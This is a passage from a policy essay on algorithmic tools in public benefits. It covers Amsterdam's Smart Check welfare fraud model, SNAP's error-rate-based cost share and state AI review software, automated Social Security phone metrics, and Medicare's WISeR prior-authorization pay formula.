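The success at Homeland Security was also fragile. After Kelly left, her post was empty for ten months. Her successor had less experience with privacy policy and pushed less hard, and a new department head moved some of the office's authority elsewhere.

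Environmental assessments have lasted better. Many American agencies resisted these assessments when a 1970 law first required them. Then courts began to halt projects whose assessments were inadequate, and a White House council issued increasingly detailed rules. Agency staff credit this outside pressure with making environmental concerns a normal part of their work. When Bamberger and Mulligan wrote, nobody had challenged a privacy assessment in court.

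### What publication adds

Defenders of Canada's system can reply that an assessment can be useful without being impartial, because publication lets other people find its faults. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, interviewed an immigration lawyer who reads the published assessments to learn how software affects clients' cases. Some of those cases determine whether a person can work in Canada or must live apart from a spouse. Selbst similarly argues that companies' records, even if incomplete, can help lawmakers write better rules later.

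The passport case supports this reply. Outsiders raised risks that the State Department had left out, and the department made the passports safer. But they were commenting on a finished proposal, so they could only improve the chips. Nobody reconsidered whether passports needed radio chips at all. Bamberger and Mulligan expect the same result whenever the public first hears about a system late in its development.

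An earlier proposal, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), would have given outsiders one period to comment and another to challenge an agency that had assessed its system badly. Canada's form awards points for consultation, but the directive sets aside no time for the public to respond before launch.

Publishing an assessment also can't reveal information that the form doesn't collect. A lawyer who reads a Canadian assessment can object to biased data or the lack of an appeal process, but won't learn whether the department has already spent the expected savings. The Treasury Board could add questions on whether a budget counts on the savings, whether anyone's pay or promotion depends on them, and who bears the consequences of a wrong decision. Some officials would give bland answers, but an auditor could check them against the budget, which is easier than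 judging whether the stakes of a decision are "very high".

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did nearly everything that advocates of careful assessment recommend. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a program to select welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers had been making these selections, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It also expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

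The program was trained on 3,400 past investigations and scored each application using 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It left out nationality, gender and age. The city carried out a human rights assessment, tested the program for bias, and consulted its data protection officer, an independent privacy commission and the accounting firm Deloitte, all of whom approved.

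The Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients and their advocates, objected to the project, and its objections led the city to use fewer facts about applicants. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

The first test ran the program on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. The program was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch citizens than those who were. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the detailed figures for this version, which also show how much the result depends on the definition of fairness.

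| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share the program flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share it flagged wrongly | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The program looks unfair to foreigners on the measure in the second row, but unfair to Dutch citizens on the third, because it was more often wrong when it flagged a Dutch citizen. An imperfect program generally can't equalise all of these measures when two groups differ in how often their applications contain errors. The city chose to equalise the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

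To correct the bias, the data team gave past cases different weights. Among applications with real errors, for instance, those from people with non-Western nationalities now counted for less. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested the program was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the public register of algorithms, the City of Amsterdam stated that the program treated groups more equally than the existing process and was better than staff at choosing cases.

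Between June and August 2023 the city tried the program on nearly 1,600 real applications, and both claims turned out to be wrong. The program flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was hardly any better at finding errors. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than foreigners. In November Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

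Part of the failure was technical. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of recipients. Lighthouse Reports thinks the program therefore needed a higher threshold, which would have been easy to set. The reversed bias is harder to explain.

The team also seems to have treated the bias test as a target. It knew the city would cancel the project if the known bias remained, so it tried to correct only for nationality. Parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened this gap. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

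The assessments done on paper would have let Smart Check launch. The city stopped it because it had run a trial with two tests set in advance and had a politician who could act on the results. Groot Wassink told the city council that a program with so much bias would have been very difficult to justify. Dutch voters remembered the childcare benefits affair, so a second scandal would have harmed him far more than the forecast savings would have helped him. The city also did not yet depend on those savings, whereas an agency in Robodebt's position would have had much more reason to carry on despite the same evidence.

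Smart Check also gives some support to the catalyst view. To evaluate the program, the city tested its caseworkers for the first time and found that they were biased too, wrongly flagging women and Dutch citizens more often than others. Automation had exposed a fault in the old process, but the city did not fix it. It went back to using caseworkers and promised a report on human bias, which it had postponed several times by June 2025.

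Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who informally advised the city, asked why it did not build software to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. That software would have increased the city's spending, whereas Smart Check was expected to save €2.4 million a year. Testing Smart Check for bias did not give anyone a reason to compare the two programs.

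## What happens when the metric and the AI change together?

Amsterdam could drop Smart Check at little financial cost because its budget did not yet depend on the savings. American states are now buying software to check for errors in cases under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, just as a new federal law makes their budgets depend on how many errors they make. SNAP gave 42.4 million people $95.8 billion for groceries in fiscal 2025. States decide who qualifies and how much each household gets. The federal government has always paid for the benefits, and states have paid only part of the cost of running the programme.

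### A bill that depends on errors

In July 2025 Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which requires states to pay a share of SNAP benefits from October 2027, when fiscal 2028 begins. Each state's share depends on its payment error rate, the percentage of benefit money that it pays in the wrong amount. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*, count the states in each band on their fiscal 2025 rates:

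| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | States in this band |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | 9 |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to under 13.33% | 15% | 13 |
| 13.33% or more | 0% at first, 15% from fiscal 2030 | 6, plus Washington, D.C. |

Bergh and Rosenbaum of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research group, estimate that states would owe about $9 billion in the first year, $1.9 billion of it from California. A state may base that first bill on its error rate from either fiscal 2025 or fiscal 2026. Each later bill depends on the rate from three years earlier.

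The temporary exemption in the last row reportedly won the votes of the senators from Alaska, where the rate was 23%. The exemption can penalise improvement. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a year and may now owe about $100 million, but it would have owed nothing for fiscal 2028 if it had not improved. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) accuses officials in New Mexico and Maryland of manoeuvring to keep their rates high enough to qualify. It is illegal for a state to pay people the wrong amount deliberately, but it can make no effort to improve.

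### What the formula rewards

Corinth (2026), in *Paying for Payment Errors*, works out whether a state gains or loses by enrolling a given household. Auditors compare the benefit each household received with the benefit it should have received. If an eligible household's benefit was wrong by $58 a month or less, they ignore the difference. Otherwise they count all of it, whether the household got too much or too little. The payment error rate is E/B, where E is the sum of the counted errors and B is the total the state paid.

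If the state enrols another household with a benefit of b and an expected error of e, its rate changes from E/B to (E + e)/(B + b). The rate falls only if e/b is less than E/B, that is, if the household's expected error as a share of its benefit is below the state's current rate.

For example, a state pays out 1,000,000, of which 100,000 is in error, so its error rate is 10%. It then enrols more households, whose benefits come to 30,000. If the expected error rate on these new payments is 20%, total errors rise to 106,000 and the state's rate rises to 10.29%. If it is 5%, the state's rate falls to 9.85%. As a state's rate improves, new households need a lower expected error rate to reduce it further. Enrolling a household with an expected error rate of 8% lowers the overall rate in a state at 10% but raises it in a state at 6%.

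Wrongful denials don't enter the calculation, because the auditors sample only households that receive benefits. The Department of Agriculture measures these denials separately, but without comparable penalties. Corinth shows that a state's rate goes up when it rejects a family whose income is easy to confirm, because it loses a correct payment from B. Many critics' conclusion that states gain by turning people away is therefore too simple. The danger is to eligible people whose circumstances are hard to verify, who probably include those with irregular hours or changing living arrangements.

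To see how strong this incentive can be, suppose 150,000 of the state's original 1,000,000 goes to households with irregular pay, and 60,000 of this is overpayment. The other 850,000 contains 40,000 in errors.

| What the state does about irregular pay | Benefits paid | Errors | Error rate | State owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10.0% | 150,000 |
| Checks every case and pays the right amount | 940,000 | 40,000 | 4.3% | 0 |
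| Drives all these households out | 850,000 | 40,000 | 4.7% | 0 |

Careful checking produces the best rate, as Corinth's argument suggests. But driving the households out saves the state just as much on its bill, and it costs those households 90,000 they were entitled to. A state can't lawfully expel them, but it can ask for documents that many of them will fail to produce. Checking properly takes trained staff, and the same law cut the federal share of states' administrative costs from 50% to 25% in October 2026. A state that still owes a share of benefits also has reason to want fewer recipients, because it pays a percentage of the total benefits.

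The metric has other faults. If a household is due $300, the error is 25% of what the state paid if it gets $400, but 50% if it gets $200. Overpaying an eligible household by up to $58 even lowers the rate slightly, since it adds to B but not to E. Corinth proposes dividing by what households should have received, which makes the error 33% in both cases. His follow-up, AEI's *How Fixing SNAP’s Payment Error Rate Formula Would Change State Cost Shares* (2026), found that, on fiscal 2025 figures, this correction would push seven states above 13.33%, excusing them from paying in fiscal 2028. States overall would owe $2.7 billion less.

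Paperwork faults can count as payment errors too. According to CBPP's *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System*, auditors since 2022 have treated the whole benefit as an overpayment when a case has certain procedural faults, even if the family was eligible and received the right amount. This gives a state a reason to demand more documents even when it pays everyone correctly.

### Small samples and biased audits

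*The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) argues that the payment error rate is too imprecise to determine what states owe. In fiscal 2023, states reviewed 45,467 of 22.2 million cases, and federal staff rechecked about a third of the reviewed cases. The average standard error was about 1.1 percentage points, so a typical 95% confidence interval for a state's rate was about 4.4 points wide. The 5% and 10% bands used to set what states owe each span only two points. Illinois had a rate of 9.91% that year. A fresh sample would have had a 51% chance of putting the state in the 10% band and a 46% chance of putting it in the 15% band.

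An older system of penalties, still in force, allows for this uncertainty, but the cost share does not. The penalties apply only when even the low end of a state's range is more than 5% above the national rate for two years running.

Bauer and Schanzenbach's conclusion that a state's share is largely random holds for many states near a boundary, but it understates how much states really differ. Corinth found that fiscal 2024 rates explain 76% of the variation in fiscal 2025 rates. Larger samples would also help. Four times as many reviews would roughly halve the uncertainty. Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate that the present reviews cost about $100 million a year, so this would add some $300 million a year. That is a lot for an audit but little compared with a $9 billion bill.

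Larger samples would not stop a state from cheating, because states carry out the first review of their own cases. In September 2015 the Department of Agriculture's inspector general reported that some states had used private consultants and error review committees to report fewer errors rather than make fewer. The inspector general blamed a conflict of interest, because states risked a penalty if they reported their errors honestly and could win a bonus if they reported few.

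The Justice Department later alleged that one consultant had taught state reviewers to give extra scrutiny to cases in which they had found an error, ask recipients leading questions that would make the error disappear, and find reasons to drop other cases from the sample. In 2017 Virginia and Wisconsin each agreed to pay about $7 million to settle such allegations, and Alaska about $2.5 million. Texas and Florida later settled for about $15 million and $17.5 million.

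The department trusted the data so little that it published no national rate for fiscal 2015 or 2016. The rate was 3.66% just before this gap and 6.3% just after it. Some of the increase may have been real, but much of it probably came from more honest counting. In 2018 Congress told the department to make sure the audits produced accurate and statistically valid results, according to ACLU of Mississippi's *SNAP Payment Error Rates* (2025). Federal rechecks now make cheating harder, but the reward for it is far larger than the old bonuses, which totaled about $48 million a year across all states.

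### Why are fewer people getting food assistance?

The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, although unemployment rose slightly. The number fell in every state except Alaska.

Arizona's caseload fell by 50%. The state aimed to cut its error rate from 10.8% to below 6%, and could have owed nearly $300 million a year if it failed. According to Bergh and Rosenbaum, the state demanded far more documents shortly after laying off hundreds of claims staff. Some applicants said the state had told them to get a signed statement that nobody else lived in their home. Others had the right papers but couldn't get through by phone for the required interview. The state has since dropped the rule that everyone must prove who lives with them.

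If the cost share caused the national fall in caseloads, they should have dropped most in the states with the most to gain from a lower error rate. Corinth tested this by grouping states by their fiscal 2024 error rates, because states did not learn their official 2025 rates until June 2026.

| Fiscal 2024 error rate | Reason to cut errors in fiscal 2026 | Average change in caseload |
|---|---|---|
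| Below 6% | Moderate | −7.0% |
| 6% to 13.33% | Strong | −10.3% (−9.0% without Arizona) |
| Above 13.33% | Little or none | −7.2% |

The differences are small and not statistically significant, and they disappear when larger states get more weight. Individual states don't fit the prediction well either. Delaware's caseload fell by 17.8% even though its error rate was high enough to exempt it at first, while Minnesota had a strong reason to cut errors and its caseload fell by only 1.7%.

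This is good evidence against the simplest account, in which states cut their rolls in proportion to the bill they face. But Corinth compares states in different bands, so his method cannot detect an effect that the law has on all of them, as he acknowledges. There are signs of such an effect in Georgia, which is exempt until at least fiscal 2029 yet now makes most households prove their eligibility twice as often. The states with rates below 6% are also an imperfect comparison group, because their rates could rise to that threshold, and Nebraska's is 5.9%.

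The law also extended work requirements to people up to age 64 and to parents of older children, and it ended eligibility for some refugees and asylum seekers. States may also have cut staff because they expected to lose federal money for administration. A 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 disrupted payments. Caseloads had been falling modestly before any of this.

Bergh and Rosenbaum think states' efforts to limit their costs explain part of the decline, because the law did not target children, yet at least 1.5 million have lost benefits in the 19 states with data. This evidence is suggestive, but some of those children may have lost benefits because their parents came under the new work rules and left the programme. A better test would count the eligible families that states turned away, which total caseload figures don't show.

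### What the software does

Software probably had little to do with the fall up to April 2026. Michigan's tool was only a few months old by then, and in Arizona the damage came from paperwork and too few staff. But the cost share is a large part of why states are buying such software. An employee of SAS, a software company that sells a product for finding SNAP errors, says these tools went from a "nice-to-have" to a "must-have" as states discovered what they might owe.

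The Michigan Department of Health and Human Services uses the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), a program that runs on Google's Vertex AI and combines AI with fixed rules. Before the state approves a case, MiCARA checks the file line by line and flags possible mistakes or inconsistencies, according to News From The States' *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). A separate, older tool reads scanned documents such as pay stubs and enters the figures. Officials say that staff make every decision.

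In March 2026 David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators that the program had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months, far more than staff could have done by hand. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* adds that about 1,500 of these reviews caught more than $150,000 in potential errors, or roughly $100 each. Michigan pays out about $3 billion a year, so its error rate of nearly 10% amounts to about $75 million in errors every quarter. The potential errors the program caught equal 0.2% of that. Even if each would have recurred every month for a year, the share would be about 2.4%. The program may find much more once it covers every case, as the state intends.

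These were also only potential errors. Michigan has not disclosed how often the program flags cases that contain no errors. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan has asked for records showing how well the program works, especially on complicated applications and those from people whose first language isn't English. The state has particular reason to publish such figures because its automated unemployment benefits system, MiDAS, made tens of thousands of false fraud findings a decade ago.

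Nevada spent about $1 million on the SAS product, which gives each possible error in the state's caseload a risk score so that staff can start with the most likely ones. According to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, SAS reported that the product helped staff find $130,000 in monthly overpayments in its first two months. Nevada says the system has not led to any wrongful denials or delays, but it has not published a test that would show this. West Virginia paid nearly $900,000 for the same product and expects it to be fully working by early 2027. Officials in all three states say the software assists caseworkers and doesn't replace them.

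Nevada's purchase makes financial sense even if the software does very little. The state's error rate was 6.22%. Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that it would owe about $50 million a year in the 5% band, which implies that it pays out about $83 million a month in benefits. Correcting $130,000 a month would lower the error rate by about 0.16 points, to 6.06%. With a standard error of 1.1 points, that would raise the chance of an audited rate below 6% from about 42% to 48%. A six-point increase in the chance of saving $50 million is worth $3 million a year, three times what the software cost.

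The same arithmetic would apply if the $130,000 disappeared from the audit because families had given up. Software can contribute to this without deciding anything. It flags a case, a caseworker asks for another document, and a family that can't find it in time gets no food money. The payment error rate would improve if the family's expected error was high. To tell the two outcomes apart, a state would have to follow up with the people it flagged and find out whether those who dropped out had been eligible.

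Amanda Renteria, who runs the civic technology group Code for America, recommends trying such systems in a few small counties first and watching for sharp drops in eligibility, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*. Comparing those counties with similar ones that lacked the software would show its effect much better than any of the figures so far. Florida could easily afford such a trial, since it has set aside $4 million for machine learning to cut its error rate and has about $900 million a year at stake.

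AI could also help recipients. A program that compares a pay stub with the amount typed into a form can catch an underpayment as readily as an overpayment, and underpayments count more against a state's rate. If the program confirms a family's income from records the state already holds, the family has less to prove. But Nevada's reported results cover only overpayments, and Michigan's do not separate overpayments from underpayments.

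Because of the payment error rate, a state can even lose money by collecting more information. Code for America's *SNAP Policy Choices That Could Cost States Billions* explains that when a state's computers continuously collect wage data for Medicaid, the health programme for poorer people, SNAP staff have to act on each change at once, even if the recipient had no duty to report it. If they fall behind, the state's payment errors can rise. Code for America therefore advises states with combined systems to check wages for Medicaid only at regular renewals. U.S. Digital Response's *Is This Working?* also advises states to concentrate on errors above the $58 limit, since smaller ones don't affect the rate. This advice is sensible for a state that wants to protect its budget, but it is a problem for the catalyst view, because here an agency can save money by collecting less information about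 its own faults.

### Should Congress delay the cost share?

Defenders of the cost share point out that under the old arrangement, states decided who got benefits while the federal government paid for nearly all their mistakes. AEI's *SNAP’s New Cost Share Requirement Is a Blunt, But Necessary Tool* (2026) notes that the national error rate was 10.62% in fiscal 2025, compared with an average of 6.6% from 2017 to 2019. Angela Rachidi of AEI, a conservative think tank, argues in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach* (2026) that overpayments also harm the families who get them. States have to try to reclaim the money, often by reducing later benefits, even when the state made the mistake.

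These are reasonable arguments for making states pay something for their errors. They are weaker as a defence of this metric, because a wrongful denial costs the state nothing, even though it harms a family more than an overpayment the family must repay. No one can yet say that the law has improved accuracy. Nearly a quarter of states cut their error rates by at least a percentage point in fiscal 2025, but the law took effect more than three-quarters of the way through that year. The first rates from a full year under the law are due in June 2027.

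The main argument for delay is that states have had too little time. Bergh and Rosenbaum say that new staff often need a year or more to master the rules, and that new computer systems can take several years. The federal government also published its guidance on immigrants' eligibility late, on 9 December 2025, after the grace period for mistakes had expired, and corrected it the next day. State and local governments asked Congress to postpone the cost share until fiscal 2030 and to exclude from the audits October and November 2025, when the shutdown disrupted their work (StateScoop, *States urge Congress to halt SNAP's financial restructuring*).

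Bauer and Schanzenbach want Congress to repeal the cost share. They think a delay isn't enough because the rate will be just as imprecise in 2030. Bergh and Rosenbaum want a delay now and repeal later. Both pairs warn that some states may leave SNAP if they can't pay, which would end benefits for everyone there, regardless of how accurately the state had paid them.

On 6 December 2026, the leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees released a farm bill that would postpone the cost share until fiscal 2030, according to Higham (2026), in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*. Republicans had earlier offered a one-year delay. The bill has not passed, and The Highland County Press' *New version of farm bill delays Republicans' SNAP changes by two years* reports that dozens of Republican lawmakers are rebelling against the concession. Just before the deal,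 Boccia and Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, urged Congress not to let states with high error rates keep billing federal taxpayers for their errors.

A delay would relieve state budgets but might do little to ease the pressure on applicants. Under the present schedule, what a state owes for fiscal 2030 depends on its error rate for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Unless Congress also changes which year's error rate is used, the cases states are deciding now, some with the help of AI, will determine what they owe.

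## Which repairs must come first, and what does waiting cost?

A state that delays automating food assistance until it has fixed its incentives keeps deciding claims the old way, which is often slow and error-prone. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of AI in state benefits offices, reports that 45% of SNAP denials were improper in 2023, up from 34% in 2019. Improper denials include correct refusals that a state handled badly or explained inadequately. Twenty states met the 30-day deadline for new applications less than 80% of the time, and Alaska met it only 39% of the time.

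Unemployment insurance did worse under strain. Before the pandemic, states made about 90% of first payments within three weeks. The share then fell to nearly 50% and didn't rise above 80% again until 2023. Early in the pandemic, around 250,000 people waited more than 70 days for their first payment. Hiring more staff could solve only part of the problem. Minnesota had 1,500 employees but needed about 4,000 under the federal funding formula. California found that some tasks took two to five times as long after it hired more people, because experienced staff had to train them.

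### A year's delay or a faulty launch

Suppose an agency denies 100,000 applications a year, 20,000 of them wrongly. Sound software would cut the wrongful denials to 12,000, while faulty software would double them to 40,000. Full automation roughly doubled the error rate in Michigan's fraud cases. The agency can launch the software now, or first spend a year on repairs that are certain to remove any fault.

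Waiting leads to 8,000 wrongful denials that sound software would have prevented. A fault causes 28,000 a year for as long as it lasts. If p is the chance of a fault and T is the number of years the agency takes to find and fix it, then launching now causes, on average, 28,000pT − 8,000 more wrongful denials than waiting. Launching does less harm than waiting when pT is below about 0.29.

| Time to find and fix a fault | Wrongful denials after a faulty launch, compared with waiting | Launching now does less harm if the chance of a fault is below |
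|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1,000 fewer | Any chance |
| 1 year | 20,000 more | 29% |
| 22 months (about as long as Michigan took) | 43,333 more | 16% |
| 40 months (about as long as Robodebt took) | 85,333 more | 9% |

With these invented figures, an agency that corrects its mistakes within three months can reasonably launch with imperfect incentives, while one that takes years needs to be almost sure of its software. This suggests that the first repairs should be those that shorten T, the time an agency takes to correct its mistakes.

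This estimate depends heavily on how long the repairs take and on the assumption that every wrongful denial is equally bad. If the repairs took five years, as a reform of national budgeting easily could, the delay would lead to 40,000 wrongful denials, which is a strong argument against the strict reform-first view. But a false fraud finding that makes someone lose their home should count for far more than a late payment, and that favours waiting. An agency can also avoid much of the choice by testing the software on real cases without acting on the results, as Amsterdam did at first.

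### Measuring errors from outside

An outside body should start measuring the staff's errors before launch, because once software has replaced the staff, nobody can find out how often they would have been wrong. American courts judge whether a procedure is fair partly by its risk of wrongly depriving someone of a benefit. Ho and colleagues argue that without measured error rates, nobody can tell whether an official or a machine poses the greater risk, and that an agency that adopts AI without evaluating it probably breaks the law.

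Ho and colleagues found states experimenting with AI to detect fraud, answer questions and help decide claims, with very little rigorous testing. One state claimed that its system had taught itself all the eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog in a month. That would be a great benefit if the decisions were right, but clearing claims quickly doesn't show that they were. Ho and colleagues also ran their own simple audit of state chatbots, which claimants rely on for guidance, and found weaknesses. Bad advice can be harder to trace than a bad decision, because someone wrongly discouraged from applying never receives a decision they could appeal.

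Such testing is feasible, though agencies may object that it is beyond them. Ho and colleagues cite the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, which evaluated a telephone help line that over time came to combine staff with machine assistance. They regard this as the same kind of service that chatbots offer, run by an agency that was also large and short of money. Callers depend on the staff and the machine together, so a test of the software alone would miss part of what can go wrong. The example does not show that an agency will act on a bad result.

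Some evidence also weighs against relying on newspapers to find the errors. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. These governments may have failed less, but Niu suspects that they also absorb failures internally before the public can see them. The data can't separate the two explanations.

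### What a waiting time means once software answers

An outside auditor also has to check what a reported number measures. The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays American pensions and disability benefits, announced in October 2026 that the average wait on its national telephone line had fallen to 5.6 minutes, from 28 minutes two years earlier. Automation handled 40% of the calls, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026).

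The agency's inspector general had already examined the previous year's figures, after Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested an audit, as Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported. SSA (2025) said the audit had found its published metrics accurate and its service clearly better, with the average wait down from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 in September. The headline of Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) gives a very different impression of it.

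Both accounts are fair. The agency calculated its average correctly, but it used a generous definition that counts a caller who asks for a callback as having waited zero minutes. Nextgov reports that these callers waited an average of one hour and 51 minutes, while those who stayed on the line waited 59 minutes, about 43 minutes longer than the official average, which must therefore have been about 16 minutes. If that average covers only these two groups, roughly 73% of the calls were counted as zero, and the average time from dialling to speaking with an employee was about 97 minutes. Waiting for a callback is much easier than staying on hold, so the real burden on callers lies somewhere between the 16-minute and 97-minute averages.

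Automated answering can distort the average further. Suppose 100 callers each wait 20 minutes for an employee. The agency then introduces software that answers 40 of them immediately, while the other 60 still wait 20 minutes. If the agency counts all 100 calls, its average falls to 12 minutes, although nobody reaches an employee any sooner. Government Executive (2025) reported that some officials suspected SSA had begun to count the time to reach its chatbot in this way. However, the audit still described the measure as time on hold before speaking to an employee.

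Leaving automated calls out of the average wait hides callers who give up on the software. Fox News reports that automated systems handled nearly 2.9 million calls a month in fiscal 2025, up from about 300,000, and that about 25 million calls that year ended without service and were not counted in the average wait.

Much of the improvement was probably real, since the agency served 65% more callers than the year before. But it had moved employees to the telephones from its field offices, which had already lost 13% of their staff, and the inspector general didn't examine how the move affected those offices. SSA had also stopped publishing the longer hold time, which its commissioner said was to avoid discouraging people from calling. An agency about to automate its telephones should therefore agree with an outsider beforehand on a measure that doesn't change just because software answers the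 call, such as the share of callers whose problem is solved within a day, and keep publishing the old measure alongside it.

### Paying contractors: the case of WISeR

Medicare's WISeR pilot has one private firm in each of six states and pays it a share of the spending that its AI-assisted reviews prevent. Doctors there need advance approval to be sure that Medicare will pay for 13 kinds of treatment, including spinal injections for pain. If a doctor skips this step, the firm reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

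The formula for the firms' pay is in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025), which the agency updated in May 2026. For each denial that stands, a firm receives

B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q

where B is what Medicare typically spends on the treatment in that area, d is the share of claims for it that Medicare's older reviews refused in 2025, and q is a multiplier for quality. A firm with a good score has a q of 1, a middling score gives 0.95, and even the worst gives 0.90.

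Suppose B is $1,000 and d is 10%. A firm with a good score then earns $225 per denial, and one with the worst score earns $202.50. Each firm receives 1,000 requests, of which 150 fail Medicare's criteria. A careful firm with a good score refuses only those 150 and earns $33,750. A careless firm with the worst score refuses them too, along with 150 requests it should have approved. It earns more than the careful firm if at least 17 of its wrongful denials stand.

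CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* gives several answers. Besides the clinician's review of every denial and the 120-day rule on resubmissions, the firm pays for handling resubmitted requests, however many there are, and CMS may remove a firm that is often inaccurate. The firm also has to return its payment if the doctor or patient wins an appeal. Unneeded treatments can also harm patients. The safeguards are serious, and the example leaves out the costs they impose on a careless firm.

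But the strongest of them depend on doctors and patients persisting. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a doctor can appeal only after providing the treatment and billing for it, at the risk that Medicare won't pay. Private insurers' figures suggest that many denials would be overturned if challenged. *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) describes a Bloomberg analysis of five large insurers in which patients who appealed in 2025 won about half the time. People probably appeal the denials they have the best chance of overturning, so this doesn't mean that half of all denials are wrong. Potter adds that most people don't know they can appeal.

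The first results from WISeR are mixed. Two firms denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and Virtix, which covers Washington State, denied more than it approved, according to records that EFF obtained by suing CMS. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that the firm in Texas approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after its physicians had reviewed them. Private Medicare plans fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024, but WISeR covers treatments that CMS chose because it thinks doctors overuse them, so a higher denial rate is to be expected. No figures on WISeR appeals seem to be public yet, and without them or an outside review of a sample, nobody can tell how many denials were wrong.

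Delay has been the pilot's clearest harm. Firms are supposed to answer within three days, but one request waited 83 days. The Office of Senator Cantwell reports that approvals at the University of Washington's hospitals took 15 to 20 days, up from one to three before the pilot. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma rancher who made two round trips, ten hours of driving in all, to get one injection.

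The pay formula doesn't explain most of this, because slow answers lower a firm's quality score and earn it nothing. CMS rushed the launch, starting the programme six months after announcing it, even though the Ohio firm, Innovaccer, had warned that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. Waiting a year would have sacrificed little. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* expected a modest effect in the first year, partly because most of the spending is on skin substitutes for wounds, whose costs have risen mainly through higher prices.

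CMS had also paid for denials before. DLA Piper notes that auditors on contingency fees had caused denials and a significant backlog of appeals. Medicare reimburses its ordinary regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they gain nothing from a denial. CMS could pay WISeR firms a fixed fee for each review and fine them for mistakes that an independent auditor finds. If it kept the present formula, fines could still cancel the gain from wrongful denials. With $225 at stake and an auditor checking 5% of denials, the fine would have to be at least $4,500 for each wrongful denial the auditor found.

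An agency should settle payment terms before it signs a contract. CMS changed WISeR's terms in December 2025, days before the launch, so later changes are possible. But WISeR's agreements run for three years at a time, and a firm that expected to earn money from denials has good reason to resist a change.

### Keeping savings out of the budget

Robodebt was hard to stop partly because the government had already included its savings in the budget. A finance ministry could avoid this by counting savings only after an auditor has confirmed that the people who lost money weren't entitled to it.

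WISeR has a small version of this rule. CMS waits at least 120 days after each quarter before it settles a firm's pay, so that it can leave out denials the firm has since reversed. But CMS can advance half of the expected payment earlier, without adjusting it for quality, which weakens the rule.

The evidence for a broader rule is indirect, since it comes from comparing a few very different programmes. But a ministry can easily adopt the rule in the same budget that pays for the software, so it need not delay anything. The main objection is that many departments pay for new systems out of the savings they promise. Under the rule, they would need the money up front, and some useful projects might not get it. That would be a real loss, but a smaller one than being stuck with a scheme that nobody can afford to stop. This repair has to come before launch, because a ministry that removes the savings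 from its plans later must find the same money elsewhere.

### Counting wrongful denials against the agency

States face no penalty for improper SNAP denials. Counting improper denials in the same score as payment errors would give states a reason to care about both. That might not be enough, because the federal government already judges the quality of states' unemployment benefit decisions, and states met its standard only 52% of the time between 2010 and 2019.

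Weak consequences are a likely reason. A state that falls short must write an improvement plan. States submitted 874 of these in 2022, some only a few sentences long. The only harsher penalty is to withhold all the money for running the programme, and Ho and colleagues find no sign that the government has ever used it. A smaller penalty that the government was willing to impose would probably work better.

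But attaching money to a poor measure would encourage offices to game it. A benefits office could lower its count of wrongful denials by leaving doubtful claims undecided or recording them as withdrawn. So the government can add the penalty after the other repairs, once auditors have had a year or two to learn how offices get around the measure. The agency should still publish the outside estimate of wrongful denials from the first month, and the estimate should include people who dropped out after a demand for documents.

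### Who can stop the system?

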